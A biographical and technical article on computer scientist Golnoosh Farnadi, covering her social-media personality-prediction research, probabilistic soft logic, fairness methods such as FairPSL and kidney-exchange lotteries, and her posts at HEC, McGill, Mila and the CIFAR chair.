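# Golnoosh Farnadi: from social-media user modeling to fairness research at McGill and Mila

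## Doctoral work: predicting personality from social media

Golnoosh Farnadi is a computer scientist at McGill University in Montreal and a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute. She works on algorithmic fairness, the study of how to define, measure and reduce discrimination by automated systems. She holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a renewable research-funding appointment under Canada's national AI strategy. For her doctorate, she studied how to infer people's personality, age and gender from what they post and whom they befriend online.

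- 2007: bachelor's degree in computer science, Shahid Beheshti University, Tehran
- 2011: master's degree in computer science, TU Delft, the Netherlands
- 2017: joint PhD in computer science, Ghent University and KU Leuven, Belgium
- July 2017 to October 2018: postdoctoral researcher, University of California, Santa Cruz
- November 2018 to October 2020: postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, with funding from IVADO, a research and training consortium in data science and AI
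- By November 2021: assistant professor at HEC Montréal, core faculty member at Mila and Canada CIFAR AI Chair
- Later: assistant professor at McGill, with a visiting post at Google

Farnadi ranked third among the 2007 computer science graduates at Shahid Beheshti, according to her *Honors and Awards* page. She worked as a software developer at Laser Telecommunication in Tehran from April 2008 to July 2009, then as a software engineer and Android developer at West Consulting in Delft from June 2010 to September 2012. The Delft job overlapped with her master's degree.

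Martine De Cock, of Ghent University and the University of Washington Tacoma, and Marie-Francine Moens, of KU Leuven, supervised Farnadi's PhD. During the PhD, Farnadi was a visiting scholar at Tacoma, UCLA, Tsinghua University in Beijing and Microsoft Research in Redmond. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the thesis on its *Golnoosh Farnadi* page as *User Modeling in Social Media*, in Dutch *Gebruikersmodellen in sociale media* (KU Leuven, 2017).

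### User modeling and the five traits

User modeling means inferring a person's traits from data they leave behind, usually with a machine-learning model, which is a mathematical function with adjustable settings. A computer adjusts the settings until the function's outputs come close to the known answers in a set of examples, called the training data. For personality, each example pairs one person's posts with their score on a psychological questionnaire. The trained model can then estimate a score from the posts of someone who never filled in the questionnaire.

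The scores usually come from the Big Five, a scale of five personality traits. Openness covers imagination, curiosity and a liking for change. Conscientiousness is a preference for order, planning and long-term goals. Extroversion is a tendency to seek company and stimulation, and agreeableness is a tendency to trust others and cooperate easily. Emotional stability, which many studies score in reverse as neuroticism, is the absence of mood swings, anxiety and anger.

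The journal *User Modeling and User-Adapted Interaction* published *Computational personality recognition in social media* on 5 February 2016. Farnadi, Sitaraman and colleagues noted that personality questionnaires have between 20 and 360 questions, and that few people will answer them just to get better search results or product recommendations. Software that inferred personality from existing posts would make the questionnaire unnecessary. Many researchers had already built such software, but with different features, methods and data, so the team applied a common set of methods to data from three platforms.

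### What the 2016 study measured

The Facebook data came from myPersonality, an app launched in 2007 whose users took psychological tests, saw their results and could donate their scores and profile data to research. Farnadi and colleagues drew a random sample of 3,731 English-language users. The Twitter data came from 102 people recruited through an advertising campaign, who filled in a ten-question personality test. Only 44 of them wrote in English, averaging 19 tweets each.

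For YouTube, the team used 404 video blogs that other researchers had collected. The scores here have a different meaning because they come from paid annotators, who watched one minute of each video and rated the speaker's personality. A model trained on these ratings predicts a stranger's impression of the speaker, which may not match how the speaker would answer a questionnaire.

The team computed features from the text using standard dictionaries. The LIWC program produced 81 counts per person, such as the number of angry words, swear words or words about work. Other tools scored positive and negative sentiment, word length, readability and the age at which children usually learn a word. The Facebook models also used age, gender and counts of friends, Likes, groups and status updates. The YouTube models used gender and 25 measurements of sound and picture, including pitch, speaking time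 and closeness to the camera.

The study first compared predicting the five traits separately with predicting them together. Since the traits correlate (on Facebook, neurotic users tended to be less extroverted), an estimate of one could help predict another. One joint method, stacking, predicts each trait alone, then predicts it again with the other four estimates as extra inputs. Another, regressor chains, predicts the traits in sequence, adding each estimate to the inputs for the next, and averages the results over ten random orderings. The joint methods often did slightly better than separate prediction, but the differences were not statistically significant.

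How well any of this worked depends on the comparison. The team used a baseline that ignores the posts altogether and gives everyone the average score in the training data. They split each dataset into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth and rotated. Their measure of improvement was

R² = 100 × (1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²)

which is the percentage of the baseline's squared error that the model removes. Zero means that the posts added nothing, and 100 would be perfect prediction. The table gives the best result for each trait among the eight methods that the team compared. Picking the best of eight flatters the models a little.

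| Trait | Facebook (3,731 users) | YouTube (404) | Twitter (44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extroversion | 7.5% | 24.8%* | 6.6% |
| Agreeableness | 2.7% | 33.1%* | 11.0% |
| Conscientiousness | 5.9% | 20.3%* | 12.2% |
| Emotional stability | 5.8% | 20.4%* | 21.0% |
| Openness | 3.6% | 7.9% | 17.8% |

*Significantly better than the baseline at the 5% level.

The Facebook column is the best guide to how well the models predict self-reported personality, because 44 Twitter users are too few to support much. The Facebook results are not impressive. Even for extroversion, the easiest trait to predict, the best model reduced the typical error (the root mean square error) from the baseline's 0.807 to 0.776 on a scale from 1 to 5. The YouTube figures are far better, probably in part because the models had some of the same evidence as the annotators, including the speaker's voice, gaze and words.

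Farnadi and colleagues also found that adding training examples from another platform mostly left accuracy flat or lowered it. For agreeableness on Twitter, R² dropped from 9.8% to 3.7% with the Facebook examples added, and to −9.9% with the YouTube ones, which is worse than guessing the average. Even the direction of a relationship could change between datasets, with women scoring slightly higher than men on agreeableness in the Facebook data and lower in the other two. In 2013 Farnadi had reported the opposite result for transfer, finding that training examples from student essays and Facebook posts worked well across the two sources. The 2016 team attributed the difference to how similar the sources are in their scores and in how those scores were obtained.

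### Probabilistic soft logic

The regression models in that study treat each user as a separate row of numbers. The row can include how many friends someone has, but not who they are. In *Statistical Relational Learning Towards Modelling Social Media Users* (2015), Farnadi argued that such techniques "only partially model social media users" and proposed statistical relational learning instead, a kind of machine learning that combines logic with probability to learn from data about linked things, such as friends in a network.

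She started with an existing method, probabilistic soft logic (PSL). Stephen Bach and Lise Getoor, who had helped develop it, became her co-authors, and she visited Getoor's group at Santa Cruz during her PhD.

PSL begins with statements such as Young(Bob), each of which has a truth value anywhere between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Weighted rules connect the statements. One rule might be

Friend(A, B) ∧ Young(A) → Young(B)

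or in words: if A and B are friends and A is young, then B is young. Nobody expects this to hold always, and the weight expresses how much it counts. To work with values between 0 and 1, PSL redefines the logical connectives. "m and n" has the value max(0, m + n − 1), "m or n" has the value min(1, m + n), and "not m" is 1 − m.

Next comes a penalty for breaking a rule, the distance to satisfaction:

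d = max(0, value of the if-part − value of the then-part)

Suppose Ann is certainly Bob's friend (a value of 1) and is young to degree 0.9. The if-part has the value 1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.9. If the model sets Young(Bob) to 0.6, the distance is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If it sets Young(Bob) to 0.9 or above, the rule is satisfied and the penalty is zero.

A complete assignment of truth values, I, gets a probability density that shrinks as the penalties add up:

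f(I) = (1/Z) · exp(−Σ λ · dᵖ)

Here the sum runs over every instance of every rule, λ is the rule's weight, Z is a constant that makes the probabilities total 1, and p is either 1 or 2. Prediction means finding the values of the unknown statements that maximize f(I), which also minimizes the total weighted penalty. The computer learns the weights beforehand from training data.

The choice of p matters when rules conflict. Suppose Bob has a second friend, Carl, who is young only to degree 0.2, and a matching rule says that friends of people who are not young are not young. Ann's rule pulls Bob's value up to 0.9, and Carl's pulls it down to 0.2. With p = 2 and equal weights, the best compromise is halfway, at 0.55. With p = 1, Bob gets the value favored by the rule with the greater weight. The computation is tractable in both cases, and for p = 1 it is a linear optimization problem, which computers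 can solve efficiently even at large scale.

### Adding "most" and "a few"

Rules of this kind handle friends one pair at a time, so each additional young friend pushes Bob's value up a little more. Some traits may spread differently. For example, a person might take up smoking only once most of their friends smoke, and PSL could not express "most". *Statistical Relational Learning with Soft Quantifiers*, by Farnadi, Bach and colleagues, introduced PSL^Q, an extension of PSL that can express it. The paper won the best student paper award at the 2015 International Conference on Inductive Logic Programming.

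In PSL^Q a rule may contain an expression such as Most(X, Friend(Bob, X), Smokes(X)), meaning "most of Bob's friends smoke". Its truth value takes two steps to compute. The first is to find the share of Bob's friends who smoke:

s = Σ (Friend(Bob, X) ∧ Smokes(X)) / Σ Friend(Bob, X)

with both sums running over all people X. Because friendship and smoking can hold to a degree, a close friend counts for more than a distant one. The second step converts the share into a truth value with two thresholds, α and β:

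Q(s) = 0 if s < α; (s − α)/(β − α) if α ≤ s < β; 1 if s ≥ β

In the paper's illustration, "most" has thresholds α = 0.25 and β = 0.75. In an invented example, Bob has ten equally close friends, six of whom smoke. The share is 0.6, and (0.6 − 0.25)/(0.75 − 0.25) = 0.7, so "most of Bob's friends smoke" is true to degree 0.7. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4 for "a few", "a few of Bob's friends smoke" is fully true because 0.6 is above the upper threshold.

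The quantifiers make the computation harder because the formula divides one sum by another. If the data contain every friendship and only some people's traits are missing, the denominator is a fixed number and the problem stays linear. If the model has to predict the friendships, unknowns appear in both the numerator and the denominator, and the standard PSL solver cannot solve the problem. The team's algorithm starts by setting every unknown to zero and computing the quantifiers from those values. It holds the quantifiers fixed while it solves the remaining linear problem, then recomputes them from the solution and repeats.

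The journal version, *Soft quantification in statistical relational learning* (Farnadi, Bach and colleagues, 2017), tested PSL^Q on two tasks. The first was predicting who trusts whom among 2,000 users of Epinions, a consumer review site. Farnadi and colleagues scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random trust link above a random distrust link. An earlier PSL model reached 0.812 and the best PSL^Q model 0.825. The gain is small, but it does not depend on a lucky choice of thresholds, since nearly all of the ten threshold pairs they tried beat plain PSL.

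The second task was user modeling. The team collected the profiles of 3,015 members of Netlog, a social network, and of the friends of those whose profiles were public, 174,454 people in all. Members used the site for flirting, so on average 75% of a woman's friends were men. Friends were also close in age. Among members under about 25, 89% of friends were in the same age group. From the friendship links alone, PSL^Q predicted gender with an AUC of 0.84 and age group with 0.81, compared with 0.50 and 0.51 for plain PSL.

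Those last two figures are what random guessing would give, so plain PSL was a weak baseline, at least with the four rules that the team wrote for it. The method also uses "most" loosely. The thresholds that gave the best AUC were 0 and 0.5, under which "most of Bob's friends" is fully true at half of them. Still, the method can guess someone's age and gender without any text or photographs from that person, provided that their friends have disclosed theirs.

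### The approach from hiring companies

Farnadi told Davidson (2021), in *Reducing discrimination and bias in AI*, an interview for the research organization CIFAR, that companies contacted her at the end of her PhD because they wanted to use her software for hiring. She was disappointed that people were using research in ways she considered unethical. She then wrote a chapter on the negative consequences of AI, such as discrimination and bias, and changed her research topic to fairness. Mila's *Making AI fairer*, a profile for International Women's Day, gives the same account, describes the firms as recruitment companies and dates her work on trustworthy machine learning from 2017.

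Both versions come from Farnadi herself, some years after the event, and neither names a company or gives the chapter's title. The bibliographic record of the thesis does not settle the matter either, as it gives little more than the title, university and year. Her publications fit the timing. dblp lists no paper with "fairness" in its title before 2018 and several in that year, the first of them about fairness in relational models like PSL. But the change was more gradual than she made it sound in the interviews. She published a paper on privacy-preserving user profiling in 2016, before the thesis was finished, and another on profiling people with deep learning in 2018.

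The accuracy in the 2016 study seems too low to have justified using such software to hire people. Employers would probably care most about conscientiousness, for which the best Facebook model had an R² of 5.9%. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24 between predicted and actual scores. If both follow bell curves, a recruiter who compares two random applicants and picks the one with the higher prediction will get the more conscientious one about 58% of the time.

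A recruiter might answer that this is still better than chance, and that over thousands of applications a small edge adds up. There is something to this. On the same assumptions, the tenth of applicants with the highest predictions would be more conscientious than the average applicant by about 0.4 standard deviations. But roughly a third of that chosen tenth would be below average, and many conscientious people would lose out on the strength of their word counts. (The companies may have had a later and better system in mind. Mila describes a model that also drew on images and relationships, and the 2016 figures do not cover that.)

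The edge is also only in predicting questionnaire answers. None of the three datasets records how well people do their jobs, so a link between personality and job performance would need separate evidence. The YouTube figures are much better, but they would be worse grounds for hiring, if anything, because a tool built on them would automate strangers' first impressions.

The Facebook models used age and gender as features, and for extroversion and neuroticism, the feature set that included them and the activity counts predicted better than any of the text features. An employer who ran those models unchanged would be scoring applicants partly by age and sex. The people in the Facebook data had also taken a personality test out of curiosity and had nothing to gain from posting differently, but applicants would if they knew that an employer's software was analyzing their posts.

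## Fairness in connected data and in decisions: the postdoctoral years

Farnadi wrote her first papers on fairness while working at the University of California, Santa Cruz, from July 2017 to October 2018 under Lise Getoor, her co-author on the PSL papers. From November 2018 to October 2019 she was at Polytechnique Montréal under Michel Gendreau, a specialist in operations research, the mathematics of choosing the best plan when resources are limited. From November 2019 to October 2020 she was at the Université de Montréal and Mila under Simon Lacoste-Julien, a machine-learning researcher, with Gendreau as co-supervisor. Her short biography lists the two Montreal posts as one.

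*Honors and Awards* lists the IVADO fellowship that paid for both as a $270,000 scholarship plus a $45,000 research fund. It dates the fellowship 2018 to 2021, so the award may have included a third year that she did not take up.

### Two definitions of fairness

Group fairness requires similar outcomes or error rates across groups. Its simplest version is statistical parity:

P(d | s) = P(d | not s)

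Here d is a favorable decision, such as a loan, and s is membership in a group, such as women. Parity holds if women and men get loans at the same rate.

Individual fairness requires similar treatment for people who are alike in the ways that matter for the decision. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, expressed this as a Lipschitz condition, which for a yes-or-no decision is

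|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ D(x, y)

where M(x) is person x's chance of a favorable decision and D(x, y) measures how different x and y are for the task at hand. If D is 0.1, their chances may differ by at most ten percentage points. Somebody has to supply D, which means deciding which differences between people should count.

The two requirements can conflict. Suppose a bank's approval rate rises smoothly with income, and the men in its town earn more than the women. People with equal incomes have equal chances, but the bank approves 60% of men and 40% of women. It could close the gap by raising women's chances at every income, but then a man and a woman with the same income would have different chances, although the distance between them is zero. Approving everybody or nobody would satisfy both definitions, but either policy would be of little practical use to a bank.

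*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) points out that there is no conflict when the relevant features have a similar distribution in both groups. When the distributions differ, one compromise is to apply the Lipschitz condition only within each group, but this means no longer comparing the man with the woman. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) shows more generally that, under two assumptions, the most accurate predictor that satisfies statistical parity must break the Lipschitz condition, even if the condition allows differences of K times D for some very large K.

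### Discrimination through a person's links

Both definitions usually treat people as separate rows in a table. In *Fairness in Relational Domains* (2018), Farnadi, Babaki and Getoor argued that this misses some kinds of discrimination. In their example, young women with older male supervisors have worse chances of promotion than their male colleagues. Membership in the disadvantaged group depends on who supervises the women as well as on their own sex and age.

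The team described such groups with two logical formulas. One picks out the population of interest, such as student authors at a conference. The other picks out the protected part of it, such as students with no link to a top-ranked institute. The model then counts rejections. If a of the n₁ protected students and c of the n₂ other students are rejected, the rejection rates are p₁ = a/n₁ and p₂ = c/n₂, and there are three common ways to compare them:

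- risk difference: p₁ − p₂
- risk ratio: p₁/p₂
- relative chance: (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂)

According to the paper, British law uses the risk difference, the EU's Court of Justice typically uses the risk ratio, and American courts mainly use the relative chance. The choice of measure affects how bad a disparity looks. If a conference rejects 15 of 20 students from a protected group and 12 of 30 others, the risk difference is 0.35. The protected students are 1.9 times as likely to be rejected (the risk ratio) and 0.42 times as likely to be accepted (the relative chance).

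FairPSL, the team's extension of PSL, puts a limit on one of these measures. It still looks for the truth values that break the rules least, but only among solutions in which, for example, the risk difference lies between −δ and δ, for a small tolerance δ. Multiplying out the upper limit gives

n₂·a − n₁·c ≤ n₁·n₂·δ

If the data already record who belongs to which group, n₁ and n₂ are fixed numbers and the constraint is linear. The optimization problem then stays convex, so a solver can still find the solution efficiently without getting stuck in a false optimum. This guarantee would no longer apply if the model also had to predict who belongs to the protected group.

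Farnadi and colleagues tested the model on three synthetic datasets, each simulating a conference with about 100 papers and two reviewers per paper. The model inferred which authors deserved a place using only the area chairs' summaries. A tolerance of 0.001 almost eliminated the disparity. The AUC over all authors (the chance of ranking a deserving author above an undeserving one) rose from 0.834 to 0.887 in the first dataset and from 0.762 to 0.793 in the third, but fell from 0.810 to 0.776 in the second.

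The paper's conclusion that FairPSL guarantees fairness "without hurting accuracy" is therefore too strong. In the second dataset, the AUC fell for protected students, other students and non-students. The two settings that controlled discrimination were equal in that dataset, so the simulated reviewers were probably unbiased. If so, the constraint was correcting a disparity that had arisen by chance.

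*A Declarative Approach to Fairness in Relational Domains* (Farnadi, Babaki and Getoor, 2019) replaced the conference with a simulated company of 100 employees. Each employee has a label, A or B, and some favor colleagues who share their label. Managers who have not reviewed someone adopt the opinions of the managers below them. The protected group is everyone whose direct and indirect managers all have the other label. Across seven levels and kinds of bias, accuracy was again close to that of plain PSL, and it often improved for the protected group. Discrimination was worse in companies where one group worked only at the bottom.

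None of this shows how well FairPSL would work on a real company's records, where nobody knows who deserved promotion. FairPSL also requires someone to specify the discriminatory pattern in advance. Both papers list automatic discovery of such patterns as a next step.

### Searching a model for discrimination

In *Learning Fair Naive Bayes Classifiers by Discovering and Eliminating Discrimination Patterns*, Choi, Farnadi and colleagues (2019) automated the search for discrimination patterns. Their method applies to data that describes people by their own attributes, not to networks. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2020.

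A naive Bayes classifier starts with the overall odds of a favorable decision and multiplies them by one factor for each thing it knows about a person. It is called "naive" because it assumes these facts are independent of one another once the outcome is known. If an applicant leaves a question blank, the classifier omits that factor. One model can therefore make decisions from any combination of answers, which is convenient, but a check on complete forms will not cover all of them.

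Choi and colleagues defined the degree of discrimination as

Δ(x, y) = P(d | x, y) − P(d | y)

where x is sensitive information and y is other information about the person. (Strictly, y may include sensitive facts too, as long as they are not already in x.) A discrimination pattern is any x and y for which Δ is larger than a tolerance δ in either direction. Suppose an applicant who gives her income and occupation has a 0.70 chance of a loan, and the chance drops to 0.55 when she adds that she is a woman. Then Δ is −0.15, which is a pattern if the tolerance is 0.10.

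The comparison is between disclosing and not disclosing, so it understates the gap between women and men. If half of such applicants are women, 0.70 is the average of women's and men's chances, and a man with the same income and occupation must have a chance of 0.85. For the same reason, a model with no patterns at a tolerance of 0.10 can still give a woman and a man who are otherwise identical chances that differ by up to 0.20, not the 0.10 the paper states.

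If y is empty, a small Δ means approximate statistical parity. If y contains every non-sensitive fact, a small Δ amounts to a form of individual fairness in which people count as alike when they differ only in sensitive attributes. A model can pass both tests and still fail when y contains only some of those facts. In the paper's small example, with a tolerance of 0.20, the largest gap is 0.109 with y empty and 0.167 with everything disclosed, but 0.225 for people who leave one question blank.

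Checking every combination is slow, so the team used branch and bound, which adds one fact at a time and calculates the largest gap that any further facts could produce. If that gap is within the tolerance, the search skips every combination that begins this way. In the loan example, the factor for being a woman cuts the odds roughly in half, which lowers a 0.95 chance only to 0.91. The largest drop is 0.16, for applicants with a chance of about 0.58. With a tolerance of 0.20, the search would therefore not need to look at any further non-sensitive facts about the applicant.

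A large gap can matter less than a smaller one that affects more people. In COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, the pattern with the largest gap, 0.42, applied only to married white women over 30 with a particular legal status, who made up 0.02% of people. The team therefore also ranked patterns by how much the model's probabilities would have to change to remove them, which favors patterns that affect many people. The top pattern in that ranking, for married people over 30, had a gap of 0.19 and applied to 3.33% of people.

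The computer fits the model to the data, searches for the worst patterns, adds a constraint against each and fits the model again, repeating this until the search finds none. Removing one pattern often removes many others. Three constraints eliminated all 2,695 patterns that the ordinary COMPAS model had at a tolerance of 0.10.

| Dataset | Records | Possible patterns | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, retrained model | Accuracy, repaired data |
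|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 48,834 | 15 thousand | 88.0% | 87.9% | 87.8% |
| Adult (income) | 32,561 | 11 million | 81.1% | 82.7% | 32.5% |
| German (credit risk) | 1,000 | 23 billion | 69.0% | 69.6% | 68.8% |

The last column shows results for an existing method that edits the training data to remove discrimination without changing the learning procedure. These results are for its strictest setting, which ruined the Adult model. At every milder setting that Choi and colleagues tried, at least 2,470 patterns remained in COMPAS. So removing bias from the data does not reliably remove it from a model trained on that data.

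Although accuracy rose slightly on Adult and German, the retrained models fitted the data less well overall than unconstrained models, because the fairness constraints narrowed the choice of models. They still fitted the data much better than models that ignored the sensitive attributes.

The independence assumption is a more serious limit. Postcode and race may be correlated for reasons unrelated to loan repayment, and naive Bayes cannot represent that correlation. A model may therefore satisfy parity under its own probabilities while real approval rates still differ by race. Choi and colleagues acknowledged that their guarantee of group fairness does not extend to an arbitrary population.

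### A lottery for kidneys

People with kidney failure often have a relative who is willing to donate but whose blood or tissue type does not match. Kidney exchange programs let these patient-donor pairs swap kidneys. In a cycle, each pair gives a kidney and receives one. A chain starts with a donor who has no patient of their own. Cycles are short, usually three or four pairs in Europe, because surgeons have to do all the operations at the same time.

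Programs typically look for the plan with the most transplants, and several plans often tie. Suppose the most that can be achieved is four transplants, and one plan gives kidneys to Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, while another gives them to Ana, Ben, Chloe and Ema. Software that returns the first optimal plan it finds may choose Dev every time, only because of the order in which somebody entered the data.

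Farnadi, Babaki and Carvalho, in *Fairness in Kidney Exchange Programs through Optimal Solutions Enumeration*, proposed drawing lots instead. With equal odds, Dev and Ema each have a 50% chance, the other three are certain of a transplant, and the total is still four. The fuller version, by Farnadi, St-Arnaud and colleagues, in *Individual Fairness in Kidney Exchange Programs* (2021), describes several ways of setting the odds. If plan S has probability δ(S), patient v's chance is

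p(v) = Σ δ(S), summed over the plans S that include v

The computer can choose probabilities that make patients' chances as equal as possible, or that make the lowest chance as high as possible.

This method needs a list of the optimal plans before it can set the odds. If the software has found only Dev's plan, no choice of probabilities will help Ema. Drawing at random from the software's list isn't enough either, because the same four patients can often swap kidneys in different ways. If there were nine ways to arrange Dev's plan and one to arrange Ema's, giving each arrangement equal odds would give Dev a 90% chance. The team therefore merged plans that treat the same patients.

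Listing the plans is hard because there can be so many. Simulated American pools with 70 participants had an average of 788,673 optimal plans, or 10,953 after merging, counting only the pools that the software could finish. The simplest method, which repeatedly finds a plan, forbids it and solves the problem again, worked only for pools of up to 40. A specialized search reached 70 but hit the 30-minute time limit on half of the larger pools. A faster shortcut stops once every patient who appears in some optimal plan appears in at least one plan on the list. This gives each of those patients a chance, though not necessarily the fairest one.

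In the larger of the 600 simulated pools, the least fortunate patient had almost no chance of a transplant under the usual practice of using the first plan found, and the lottery raised that chance substantially. But the lottery, which aims at individual fairness, did less for patients whose antibodies react to most donors than a group-fairness method that gives them priority. In the American pools of 70, an average of 49% of these patients received transplants under the lottery, against 58% under the priority method. The lottery achieved 24.33 transplants on average and the priority method 23.67.

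A doctor might object that a lottery ignores medical need. If Ema is likely to die within months and Dev is stable on dialysis, equal odds seem wrong. The first paper presented this neutrality as an advantage because it avoids "the ethical subjectivity" of ranking patients by their characteristics. That is unconvincing in Ema's case, since ignoring urgency is an ethical judgment too. The 2021 paper was more cautious, noting that some patients are in critical condition, that others get worse while they wait, and that a model of a single moment cannot capture either.

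The objection still allows a lottery as a tiebreaker. The method accepts any ordered list of criteria for what makes a plan optimal, so a program could put urgency first and draw lots among the plans that remain. It is unclear how often a lottery would be needed. Thousands of plans still tied when the team added two further criteria, but those concerned the structure of the swaps. Urgency varies from patient to patient and would probably break many more ties. When plans still tie, a lottery is easier to defend than data-entry order.

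Some patients appear in no optimal plan and so have no chance of being selected. In the 2021 simulations, accepting one fewer transplant put 98% to 99% of patients in at least one plan. In *Adaptation, Comparison and Practical Implementation of Fairness Schemes in Kidney Exchange Programs*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2022) allowed the lottery to include any feasible plan. Their algorithm generates plans as needed instead of listing them all, and they tested it on pools of up to 256 pairs.

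Equality alone was a poor goal in this setting. Optimizing only for equal chances lost 41% of the possible transplants on average, probably because a plan that gives nobody a transplant is perfectly equal. Combining equality with the number of transplants reduced the loss to between 10% and 12%. A different rule, which maximizes the sum of the logarithms of patients' chances, lost only 0.7% on its own. It works better because the logarithm heavily penalizes chances near zero, so a plan that leaves everyone out scores badly.

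St-Arnaud and colleagues defended lotteries by citing experiments with games, in which people accepted a fair procedure in place of a fair result. A patient who loses the draw might not feel the same. They also discussed giving priority to patients who have waited a long time, but acknowledged that most of their fairness measures use no clinical information and suggested adding health status and time on dialysis. Instead of a lottery, *Fairness Without Discrimination* proposes giving each pair a priority based on how likely ordinary optimization is to include it. This takes less computation, but the priorities reflect access to a donor rather than urgency.

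### From fair predictions to fair decisions

According to CIFAR's profile, Farnadi argues for combining these methods because machine-learning researchers usually try to make predictions fair, when the decisions people make with those predictions are what need to be fair. Operations research deals with decisions directly, but its fairness methods often treat their inputs as certain and make little use of what could be learned from data.

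With FairPSL, predictions can be fair while the decisions based on them are not. It equalizes average truth values between 0 and 1, but a conference has to accept or reject. Suppose every protected student gets 0.5, while half of the others get 0.9 and half get 0.1. The averages are equal, so the predictions are fair by FairPSL's measure. But if the conference accepts everyone above 0.6, it takes half of the others and none of the protected students. In the kidney problem, the model takes the compatible pairs as given, so there is no prediction to correct, and all the unfairness comes from how the program chooses among plans.

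One remedy is to include the fairness requirement in the calculation that determines the choice. Farnadi, Babaki and Gendreau did this in a 2020 paper on influence maximization, the problem of choosing who in a network should get a message first so that it spreads furthest. The abstract on Mila's page describes an integer program, in which each person is either chosen or not, with fairness as a linear constraint or as part of the objective. The constraint then applies to the choices themselves rather than to scores that someone later converts into choices using a threshold.

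Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2021) noted in *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* that fairness constraints can make unfairness worse if they ignore how decisions change people's circumstances. For example, a bank might achieve parity by lending to people who cannot repay, and leave them with worse credit. Farnadi worked on this kind of problem at Polytechnique, where her subject, according to IVADO's profile, was fairness in sequences of decisions under uncertainty. The kidney papers do not solve it. They test one round at a time, and leave open whether repeated lotteries would stop hard-to-match patients from accumulating in the pool, a problem Canada's program has had.

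## Faculty posts, the CIFAR chair and the role at Google

In November 2020, Farnadi became an assistant professor in the Department of Decision Sciences at HEC Montréal, the Université de Montréal's business school. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, announced her AI chair on 19 January 2021. The chair came with one million dollars over five years, according to HEC Montréal's *A Canada CIFAR Chair in Artificial Intelligence is granted to Golnoosh Farnadi* (2021). Two colleagues in her department, Laurent Charlin and Jian Tang, already held chairs. Farnadi said the chair would give her "the freedom to hire students and form a research group".

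According to the same notice, before the appointment she helped organize the first Mila/IVADO summer school on bias and discrimination, in Montreal, and was scientific director of an online course that grew out of it. HEC and a biography on New America's website date the school to 2018. The other reported date, 2019, fits her career better because she was still working in California in the summer of 2018, but she could have helped organize the school from there.

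### How the posts fit together

Farnadi's main employer was first HEC and is now McGill. Mila's core academic members keep their jobs as professors at partner universities. The CIFAR chair provides additional research funding and requires membership of one of Canada's three national AI institutes: Mila, Amii in Edmonton or the Vector Institute in Toronto. Farnadi could therefore change universities within Montreal and keep both her chair and her place at Mila.

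CIFAR lets chairholders spend the money fairly freely. In Brooks (2025), *Advancing AI research in Canada*, Liam Paull, a roboticist at the Université de Montréal, said the funds are unrestricted, and others said they had used them to hire students and postdocs. In Brooks (2025), *Strengthening Canada's AI talent ecosystem*, Csaba Szepesvari of the University of Alberta added that his students could spend less time on teaching assistantships. These recipients are grateful and are quoted in the funder's own publications, but there is little reason to doubt their accounts of how they used the money. Farnadi's $200,000 a year would pay for several graduate students, though probably not for a lab as large as hers later became.

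Farnadi has a secondary post as an adjunct professor in the Department of Computer Science and Operations Research at the Université de Montréal. She held it by about 2023, while she was still at HEC. She seems to use it mainly to supervise students. On her *EQUAL Lab* page, she tells applicants that she hires students in that department as well as at McGill.

CIFAR renewed the chair on 4 December 2025, about a month before the first five years ran out. *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* (Brooks, 2025) lists Farnadi among eleven new and returning holders, again with five years of funding, but gives no amounts. As a rough guide, CIFAR appointed or renewed 42 chairs in the next round, in May 2026, for $24 million (Davidson, 2026, *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*). The average was about $570,000, a little over half of what Farnadi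 received in 2021. Her renewal came in an earlier round and may have been worth more.

The May awards brought the number of chairholders to 143 and used up the program's money, according to The Logic (2026). However, University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* reports that the government's new strategy increases the number of chairs.

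### The move to McGill

Without a dated announcement from McGill, the date of Farnadi's move there can only be inferred. Her *Teaching* page lists a machine-learning course at HEC in winter 2023 and a course on responsible AI at McGill in winter 2024. She had arrived by 4 December 2023, when she hosted the launch of a new McGill initiative as its co-director. She therefore moved between the first months of 2023 and the start of December.

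Farnadi most likely moved to McGill around September, at the start of the academic year. Her lab's list shows two of her students starting at McGill that fall. But it also shows a McGill doctoral student starting in winter 2023, when Farnadi was still teaching at HEC, so the list may pair the date a student joined her with the student's current university.

CIFAR's profile of Farnadi has not been fully updated since her move to McGill. It lists McGill as her institution but also describes her as an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal and gives her department as Decision Sciences. Those two details are probably left over from her time at HEC, which is affiliated with the Université de Montréal and has a Decision Sciences department. At McGill she works in the School of Computer Science.

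The French version of Mila's profile could also mislead readers about her rank at McGill. The heading has "professeure adjointe", meaning assistant professor, but the text has "professeure associée" for the same job. The second title is probably a translation error rather than a sign of promotion to associate professor. The usual Quebec title for that rank is "professeure agrégée", and the profile also uses "professeure associée" for her adjunct post at the Université de Montréal. McGill still listed her as an assistant professor on 24 November 2026.

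### The EQUAL Lab

Farnadi founded and runs the EQUAL Lab (EQuity and EQuality Using AI and Learning algorithms) at Mila and McGill. Its member list, which includes students starting as late as fall 2025, has 16 people on it, with three postdocs, seven doctoral students (one also listed as an intern), five master's students and one other intern, whose university isn't given. Ten of the members are at McGill, three at the Université de Montréal, and one each at HEC and Polytechnique Montréal.

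Eight of the lab's twelve degree students have a second supervisor, often from a neighboring field. For example, Farnadi and Margarida Carvalho jointly supervise William St-Arnaud, a doctoral student and the first author of the 2022 kidney exchange paper, which Carvalho co-wrote. Four of the seven doctoral students were previously interns or master's students in the lab.

The group may be smaller now. Mila's profile of Farnadi listed only eight people under current students on 30 October 2026, including postdocs and a collaborator at the University of Windsor, but the list may be incomplete.

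### The McGill Collaborative for AI and Society

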